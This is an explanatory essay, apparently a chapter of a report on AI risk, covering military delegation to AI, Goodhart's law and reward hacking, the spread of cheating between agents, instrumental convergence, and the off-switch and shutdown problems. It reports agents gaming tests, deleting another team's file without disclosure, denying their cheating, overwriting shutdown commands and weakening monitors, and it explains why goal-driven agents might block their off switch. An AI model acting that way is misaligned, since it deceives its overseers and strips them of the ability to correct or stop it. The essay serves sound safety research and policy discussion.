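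The US military also replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects that a full conversion would take a long time, and that people would become much more alert to the dangers of AI while it was under way.

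This is a strong argument against an AI suddenly seizing an army's weapons, but it has less bearing on who decides where those weapons strike. A pilot may fly a 40-year-old aircraft that no AI can control and still bomb a building because a program recommended it. Armies can adopt targeting software like Maven without replacing a single tank, so decisions can pass to software much faster than control of the equipment can. A pilot could refuse an obviously mad order, such as to bomb their own capital, but would probably not notice that an ordinary-looking target was a mistake.

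War can also make armies replace equipment faster. By 2024, Ukraine was building more than a million drones a year, which few people would have predicted before the Russian invasion. If one side's software finds and attacks targets in two minutes and the other side's officers need 20, the slower army may lose its guns before it can use them. Its commanders have a good reason to drop some checks, even if they distrust the software and nobody has used propaganda to change their minds.

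The pressure to match an opponent's speed is strongest where seconds matter, as in missile defence and electronic warfare. It is much weaker for decisions like whether to invade a country, which governments usually consider for weeks. Armies are therefore more likely to hand over many small, urgent decisions than control of the whole force. That could be enough to cause a flash war, but it would not give an AI the means to conquer a country. Steckler, too, considers poorly controlled military AI a large and present danger, and thinks that many measures against it would also make a takeover less likely.

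### Who sets the limits

US policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so the degree of human control depends largely on what officials consider appropriate.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether an AI company could set stricter limits on military use than the law does. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. Pentagon officials argued that the law and the military, not a supplier, should decide how the technology is used. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon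 labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, which is a good reason to let elected officials set military policy. But the company that built a model may know best where it fails, and officials in a hurry may not want to listen. A supplier's refusal has limited effect if the military can buy from someone else, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

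Governments could instead agree on limits with their rivals, so that neither side has to fear falling behind. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

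The word "involved" can describe very different amounts of human control. It covers both an officer who studies each target for an hour and one who has ten seconds to veto an attack. A general who switches on an autonomous weapon could claim to be involved in everything it does for the rest of the day. A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions need prior approval and what information the person approving them must have.

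A promise by both countries to require human approval would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting. Even if both countries kept the promise in peacetime, either could change that setting within minutes of a war starting.

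## When does pursuing a measurable goal become runaway optimisation?

People who hand decisions to software usually have to give it something to measure, such as profit, response time or the number of targets found. Pursuing that measure becomes runaway optimisation when it starts to harm what the measure was meant to represent and nobody corrects it in time. In tests, AI agents often find ways to raise their scores without doing the job properly. It is less clear how often the damage continues in ordinary use, where people may notice it and change the objective.

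### Goodhart's law

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodhart's law as the idea that optimising for a proxy can lead to outcomes nobody wanted. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy.

Suppose a phone company uses an AI agent to handle complaints and scores it on how many it closes. The agent has ten hours to divide between quality work and gaming. Quality work solves customers' problems. Each hour of it adds 1 point to the score and 1 to true value, meaning what the company actually wants. Gaming closes complaints without solving them. It is quicker, so each hour adds 1.5 points to the score, but it takes 1 away from true value because those customers have to start again.

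| Hours of quality work | Hours of gaming | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | −10 |

Each hour the agent moves from quality to gaming raises the score by half a point and lowers the true value by two points. A manager who saw only the score would think the agent was steadily improving.

The harm depends on how well the agent can game the score. An agent that can find only two hours' worth of complaints to close this way scores 11 and still produces a true value of 6. A more capable agent that can find eight hours' worth scores 14 and produces a true value of −6. A score that worked well for years with weak software can therefore become harmful after an upgrade.

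But a proxy does not have to be perfect, as long as quality work earns more points per hour than any shortcut the agent can find. If an hour of gaming the proxy earned only 0.9 points, the agent would stick to quality work however capable it was.

### When the objective leaves something out

The complaints score fails because gaming improves it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an objective can also do harm through what it omits.

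One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

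With invented starting values, the site might develop like this:

| Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true value, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the site has variety to spare. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers true value. The final step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers true value by nearly 2.

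Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. It rests on five assumptions:

- The objective omits at least one thing people value, and nobody ever changes it.
- Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to give up some of one thing to get more of another.
- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for people overall, which is typically the case when each further gain is worth less and costs more.
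- At least one omitted thing can become very bad.
- The system keeps going until its score is as high as it can be.

Under these assumptions, if what the goal omits can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes true value below any given level, so the loss has no bound. On the website, the loss is bounded, at least if variety and well-being can't fall below zero. The worst case is much worse for software that controls weapons.

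The theorem covers only objectives that ignore something completely. Cross and colleagues report Neth's criticism that a proxy could take account of everything people value in a simplified form. They find that such proxies can fail too, and they also look at proxies that are right about almost every outcome. In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which allow four settings. It rates three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If the agent always picks the setting it rates highest, the trains crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and one wrong rating could still be enough to cause a crash.

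This shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not that training is likely to produce that error. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. If it chose from the top 102 of the 1,024 settings and only one of them caused a crash, the chance of a crash would fall from certainty to about 1%, which is still far too high for a railway.

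Rewarding a useful intermediate step can also backfire, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). For example, a charity might give its AI agent 100 points for opening a clinic and, to encourage saving, 5 points for each day it has enough money to open one. If each clinic uses up the money and raising enough for the next takes 1,000 days, opening clinics earns about 0.1 points a day, while keeping the money earns 5. An agent that maximised its average score would raise enough for one clinic and never open it.

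### What real institutions can change

Most institutions revise their objectives over time. Companies rewrite bonus schemes that their staff have learned to exploit, and the exchanges changed their safeguards after the flash crash. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to allow for such revisions. In the extended model, people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off.

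They prove that true value then rises if the objective covers what people would currently gain most from improving, the system does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. On the website, it was right to maximise revenue and engagement at first, but a mistake to continue after all four amounts had reached 5.

Speed is an obvious problem for trading programs, which can do their damage in minutes, but a bigger problem may be that some harms are hard to see. The model assumes that people can see everything they care about at each check, whereas the website's designers left out well-being because they could not easily measure it. They would notice a fall in revenue the same day, but might take years to notice that their users had become lonelier. The model also assumes that the system does not interfere when people try to change its objective.

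Alternatively, people can limit what a system affects. If everything outside the objective stays the same, raising the score can't make any of it worse. Banks do something similar when they cap how much a trading program may buy. But a cap limits one known quantity, and nobody could list everything that a recommendation system should leave alone.

Sometimes an institution could change the objective but doesn't want to. If the website's owner keeps the revenue while users' well-being declines, the software is doing what its owner wants and is still under the owner's control. A law is more likely to remedy this harm than a better-designed objective.

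### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is the form of Goodhart's law that researchers can most easily observe in AI agents. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

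OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. Each model had about 125 runs, so 0.8% is a single run, and small differences between models could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, which suggests that agents can be made capable without cheating frequently.

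The rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and checked every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files.

Some of this may have been a misunderstanding, since nobody had told the agents not to look up the answer. When the researchers listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more with the warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when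 asked.

Cheating by AI agents is hard to count because both human inspectors and AI judges can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in the tasks that software can detect an agent using. This makes the counts more reliable, though an agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted may still escape notice.

Less is known about cheating outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking. Across all types of misbehaviour, it rated 79% of incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents cheat, because people rarely post about tasks that went well.

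Most of these cases are far from runaway optimisation. An agent that cheats on a test and then stops has spoiled one task. The damage is more likely to continue if the cheating becomes a habit or other agents copy it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments and 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

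When working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the opening round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

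Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and can learn a working method even from a rejected one. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

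Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating where honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Copying may not explain all of the cheating, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, whereas none did when the file was empty.

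Other results suggest that the spread of cheating has limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

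Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that the agents could not pass honestly. Cheating might spread less when agents can also succeed honestly. Still, a company that tested these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

### Competing for customers and voters

In those experiments, the faulty feedback came from a broken test. Customers and voters can also give faulty feedback, by rewarding a message that sounds good whether or not it is true. To study what happens when a model learns from such rewards, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

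For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

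The most striking result came from social media, where Qwen's posts won 57.5% of the contests after the second kind of training, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49). In the election task, the trained models won 52–55% of the contests, and disinformation rose by about a quarter, from 5–6% of statements to 6–7%. Disinformation rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

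Other results were weaker or went the other way. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, with disinformation falling from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The researchers also trained the models on a second simulated audience, described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation did not.

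The gains in popularity carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original in 56% of 925 comparisons. But the simulated voters could not look up a claim, whereas real voters can learn from newspapers and rival candidates when a statement is false. The experiment shows that rewarding success can make a model more deceptive, but the size of the effect varies too much to predict what would happen in a real campaign.

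*Moloch's Bargain* also reverses the order of the four-step scenario, in which propaganda comes first and runaway optimisation third. In the paper, a campaign uses its audience's reactions to shape software, which then optimises for votes and produces propaganda as a by-product, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

### One system or many

The phone company's problem comes from one agent overreaching, so the company can fix it by changing how that agent is scored. When many systems react to one another, harm may come from their interaction even if each has a sensible objective, as it did when trading programs passed the same contracts back and forth in the 2010 flash crash.

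Competition can produce the same effect more slowly. Suppose two shops have 50 customers each. One starts using an AI system that exaggerates, and it rises to 56 customers while the other falls to 44. The second shop then buys the same system, and both return to 50, but every customer now reads exaggerated claims. Either shop would fall to 44 if it stopped exaggerating alone. Both would keep their 50 if they stopped together, but that requires an agreement or a law that binds them both.

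El and Zou set the two trained versions of each model against each other, but neither version kept learning from those contests, so they did not test a race in which rivals keep training against each other. In such a race, the rivals might exaggerate more and more, or customers might stop believing either of them.

### Does delegation lead to runaway optimisation?

Delegation is not enough by itself. People have let thermostats run their heating for generations, and no thermostat has ever pursued 20°C at the expense of everything else. For a delegated system to run away, four more things generally have to be true:

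1. The objective is faulty, so the score can rise while true value falls.
2. The system is capable of finding and using the fault.
3. The feedback rewards the exploit more than honest work.
4. Nobody corrects the system in time.

A thermostat does not meet the second condition. Meeting the first three conditions may still not be enough for runaway optimisation, since Claude Opus 5.5 could see a working cheat that the check had accepted and refused to copy it.

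Delegation mainly affects the fourth condition, because it removes the chance for a person approving each action to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the first three conditions hold for 20% of systems. If people who approve each action miss the problem 5% of the time, 1% of systems run away. If people check only occasionally and miss it half the time, 10% do. In this invented example, delegation makes runaway optimisation ten times as likely without making any objective worse. But if the person approves everything without looking, removing that person changes very little.

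Runaway optimisation also happens without delegation to machines. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised, largely because managers set unrealistic sales targets. This went on for more than a decade even though people were involved at every step. Software can do the same thing faster, and thousands of copies can share the same fault. Employees can report what is happening or refuse to take part, as some at Wells Fargo did. Whether an AI agent would do so depends on how its developer trained it.

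Delegation can therefore lead to runaway optimisation, most likely where the harm is too fast for people to stop or too hard for them to see. In trading, losses appear quickly in the accounts, so the main danger is speed. In war, people may not learn of a mistake for months. Suppose an army trains a targeting program on which of its recommendations officers approve. If the officers have 36 seconds for each one, the program will learn to recommend targets that look convincing in 36 seconds, whether or not they are the right ones. Training it on later investigations of the strikes would be much better, but investigations are slow and many strikes are never investigated.

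## Why might a system pursuing a goal resist being stopped?

People can end runaway optimisation by switching the system off, unless it prevents them. The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 could not prevent a shutdown, because nothing in their code dealt with one. A system that makes plans might try to, because blocking its off switch could help it achieve its goal. This argument is convincing for an idealised agent that maximises a single fixed goal. It is much less conclusive for AI models that learn from human writing and feedback, because their training may also make them give weight to what people ask.

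### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot, whatever its original task. Stuart Russell's short version of the argument is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, repeats it.

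If a robot is certain to fetch the coffee unless somebody switches it off, and there is a 10% chance of that, its chance of success is 90%. Blocking the switch raises that to 100%, so blocking it is the better plan if the robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to reach this result, and the calculation would be the same if its goal were to make paperclips or find a cure for cancer.

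The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same subgoals even if their final goals differed, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. His examples of these subgoals include staying in operation, keeping goals unchanged, self-improvement and gaining resources. For instance, a paperclip maker and a cancer researcher could both use more computers.

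### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's world as a set of states, such as "in the kitchen" or "switched off", and the agent's goal as a reward function, which gives each state a score. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

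For example, a cleaning robot might have to choose between switching itself off for good and settling permanently in one of three rooms. If it cares only about the long run, it will pick whichever of the four states has the highest score. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Being off gets the top score in six of them, and a room does in the other 18. Staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals, and with 99 rooms it would be optimal for 99% of them.

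Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state scores 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states averages 2/3, and one that can choose among three averages 3/4. An agent that is switched off has only one state left, so it has little power.

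"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can end the game by catching the player. Most ways of scoring the game's states would favor avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the real scoring system.

The theorem covers agents that always know which state they are in and choose optimally, in worlds with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet these conditions, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower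 others.

Turner later helped extend the mathematics to many agents that do not choose optimally, but has warned against applying the original theorem directly to trained models. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. But in training, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the finished model may not pursue reward. A chatbot rewarded for polite answers, for example, may become polite without seeking reward.

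Counting goals is also a doubtful way to predict what training will produce. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows this by replacing the single "off" state with a large group of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the cleaning robot had 100 permanent standby modes and three rooms, a standby mode would have the top score in 100 of 103 cases. By the same reasoning as before, most robots should then try to go on standby.

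A sensible robot might treat the standby modes as having no important difference, but its behaviour would then depend on what it has learned to value rather than on how many states someone drew in a diagram.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the mathematics fit trained agents more closely. They considered only reward functions that lead to the best behaviour in every situation the agent met in training, and assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any of them. In some new situations, most of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that modern models apply what they learn in one situation to others. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. It could learn to honour shutdown requests in the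 same way, though experiments are needed to find out how reliably.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a kind of agent with a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot aims to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. It can switch itself off, propose an action and let the owner decide, or act at once without giving the owner a chance to stop it.

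For example, a household robot might be considering whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that this would please its owner, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the papers are important, which makes throwing them out worth −10. If the owner always decides correctly, the three choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- letting the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

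The robot does best by deferring to its owner, because the owner will stop it exactly when acting would be a mistake. The owner's choice to use the off switch or not gives the robot useful information about its goal.

Real people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, the robot loses some of the good outcomes and suffers some of the bad ones:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

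This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot were 99% sure that the papers were rubbish, it should defer only if the owner's error rate were below 1%.

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring. Acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, where e is the probability that the owner errs, so deferring is worse unless the owner never errs. The robot might still ask the owner for facts, such as whether a paper is a receipt, but it would treat the owner's disapproval as a mistake. A system that maximises a fixed proxy objective is in the same position. If its only goal is to close complaints, a manager's wish to stop it contains no information about how to close more of them.

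Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the machine has to rely on its estimate of how often people err, which may be wrong. The defence software in the story of the strait, which mistakes its own officers' orders for forgeries, in effect overestimates how often people err.

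*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. But both versions assume the robot's goal is to give people what they want, which is one of the hardest things to ensure. The original paper also makes the owner's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the papers another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

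Making the robot more uncertain is not a complete solution either, because a robot that doubts everything will keep interrupting its owner or do nothing. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would have a commercial reason to make them more confident.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the problem of building a useful agent that people can always switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause a button press, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

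It is difficult to meet all three by giving shutdown a score. For example, a delivery robot might value continuing its work at 10. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The robot can reduce the chance of shutdown to 10% by blocking the button, or raise it to 90% by trying to press the button itself.

| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Try to press it |
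|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **9.4** | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 13 | 10.6 | **15.4** |

The robot blocks the button if the score for shutdown is too low, and tries to get itself shut down if the score is too high. If shutdown and carrying on are worth the same, it has no reason to do either, but a single extra delivery could make carrying on worth 11 and give it a reason to block the button. Designers could adjust the score for shutdown whenever this happened, but the robot would still have no reason to repair a broken button.

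Thornley proves a general version of this result. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. *The Shutdown Problem* also shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. For example, a robot that cares about the next ten years of deliveries might spend a week defending its button, while one that cares only about today's deliveries would not.

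The most questionable assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would like to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefers to drop it when its owner objects. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request to stop is also a warning that continuing may do harm, so a system that cares about harm should take it seriously.

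Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that special training would be needed only if the agent otherwise cared too little about what people want. Their disagreement is about what training produces, which the theorem can't settle. The theorem does show that competence alone doesn't make an agent willing to be shut down, so developers have to build in that willingness.

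One proposal is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid world, where they could press a button to postpone shutdown. The researchers rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for varying how long they ran. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, so they had no general tendency to extend their runs.

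Thorstad objects that being neutral about how long a run lasts makes agents less useful. If a run lasts two steps but pressing a button would extend it to five, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time, even if the longer run would collect a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown and how much damage it could do.

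### From useful resources to removing people

Even if power is useful for almost any goal, an agent may not seek it at everyone else's expense. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI systems would pursue power, and that they would care so little about the consequences that they would do so to a catastrophic degree.

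In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with random desires would tend to do. The paper finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the same desires, as Bostrom expected. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might reduce the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

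A critic objected that Gallow's simplest model leaves out the main reason to seek power, which is to be in a better position later. Gallow replied that this model was only a starting point and that the paper extends the results to sequences of decisions.

Other philosophers question particular steps in the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not protect their goals, because once an agent gives up a goal, not pursuing it is no longer a failure. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do, partly because we cannot always rank their options.

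Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could outsmart humanity relies on general intelligence, which would include the ability to ask which goals are worth pursuing. The claim that a superintelligence might still devote itself to making paperclips relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. An AI with general intelligence might reconsider its goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to outsmart humanity.

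However, a system that can question its goal may still keep it, just as a fraudster may understand every argument against fraud and carry on. An AI also doesn't need to outsmart all of humanity to block one off switch, so instrumental intelligence might be enough for a smaller loss of control.

*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* criticises an argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI. The essay describes the general mistake of throwing away specific information and reasoning from a vaguer category. For example, most whole numbers a computer can store in 32 bits are larger than a million, but this is no reason to expect a new acquaintance to have a million children.

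The essay claims that people make the same mistake when they reason that an AI that builds football stadiums will probably eliminate threats because it pursues goals and agents pursuing goals often do. Building a stadium requires negotiating with suppliers and planners, but it doesn't require getting rid of them.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader replied that the example is too easy because a stadium is eventually finished. An AI told to maximise a stadium's income for ever could always use more money and control. The essay accepts that AI systems under attack are more worrying, because they have to deal with threats to succeed. Defence software, for example, could learn to resist enemy hackers without resisting its own officers, but only if it can tell them apart.

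The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond to a similar objection, that countries seek power without destroying all their rivals. They agree with the general point, but note that fear of retaliation often restrains countries, and that people might not be able to make a far more powerful AI fear retaliation. They also suggest that AI systems would have more reason to resist if people constantly destroyed them and replaced them with better models. AI companies already treat their products in a similar way, but this gives a system reason to resist only if it has goals that replacement would frustrate.

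### What resistance requires

A simple way to combine these arguments is that a goal-directed system has a reason to resist if:

increase in its chance of continuing × value of continuing > cost of resisting

The value of continuing is how much more of its goal the system expects to achieve if it stays on. The downside of resisting includes the effort, the risk of making things worse, and any weight the system gives to obeying people. On an invented scale, continuing might be worth 1 to an agent booking a flight and 1,000 to an agent managing a fund for ten years. Suppose resisting would raise the chance of continuing by 10 percentage points and has a downside of 5. The flight agent would gain only 0.1, so it should let people stop it. The fund agent would gain 100, so it would have reason to resist unless its training had raised the downside to 200.

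Resistance is therefore most likely when a system's goals outlast any single task. A short task can also give a system a reason to resist, as with the coffee robot, but that reason lasts only until the task is done and rarely leads to anything elaborate. Companies can limit the danger by giving agents short tasks and starting them afresh each time, although this makes the agents less useful for work that takes months.

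The system must also be able to represent the possibility that someone will stop it and take that into account when choosing what to do, which does not require consciousness. Knight Capital's program lacked this ability. A modern AI agent might learn of a planned shutdown by reading its operator's emails.

Finally, the system must estimate that resisting might work. A trading agent has little to gain from hiding its off switch if it predicts that the exchange can refuse all its orders. But the estimate could be wrong, and a failed attempt might still do damage. If people have given the system the passwords, money or weapons it needs, it could correctly estimate that resisting might work, so delegation makes resistance more likely.

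Runaway optimisation makes a conflict over shutdown more likely, because people have more reason to stop a system that is doing harm. But it does not by itself give the system long-term goals, awareness of a shutdown or the means to prevent one. Greater capability can help a system recognise and prevent a shutdown, and it also makes the system better at exploiting a faulty objective. Runaway optimisation and resistance to shutdown could therefore both become more common as systems become more capable, even if neither causes the other.

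## Have AI systems interfered with human oversight?

AI agents have ignored shutdown requests, broken out of closed test environments and weakened the systems that monitored them. Some of this happened in experiments designed to provoke it, but in 2026 it also happened on real company networks. In most cases the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task or pass a test, and there is little evidence that they valued staying in operation for its own sake.

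### Shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a small program to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running it again would shut the model down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command and carried on with the maths. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

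Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if that interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

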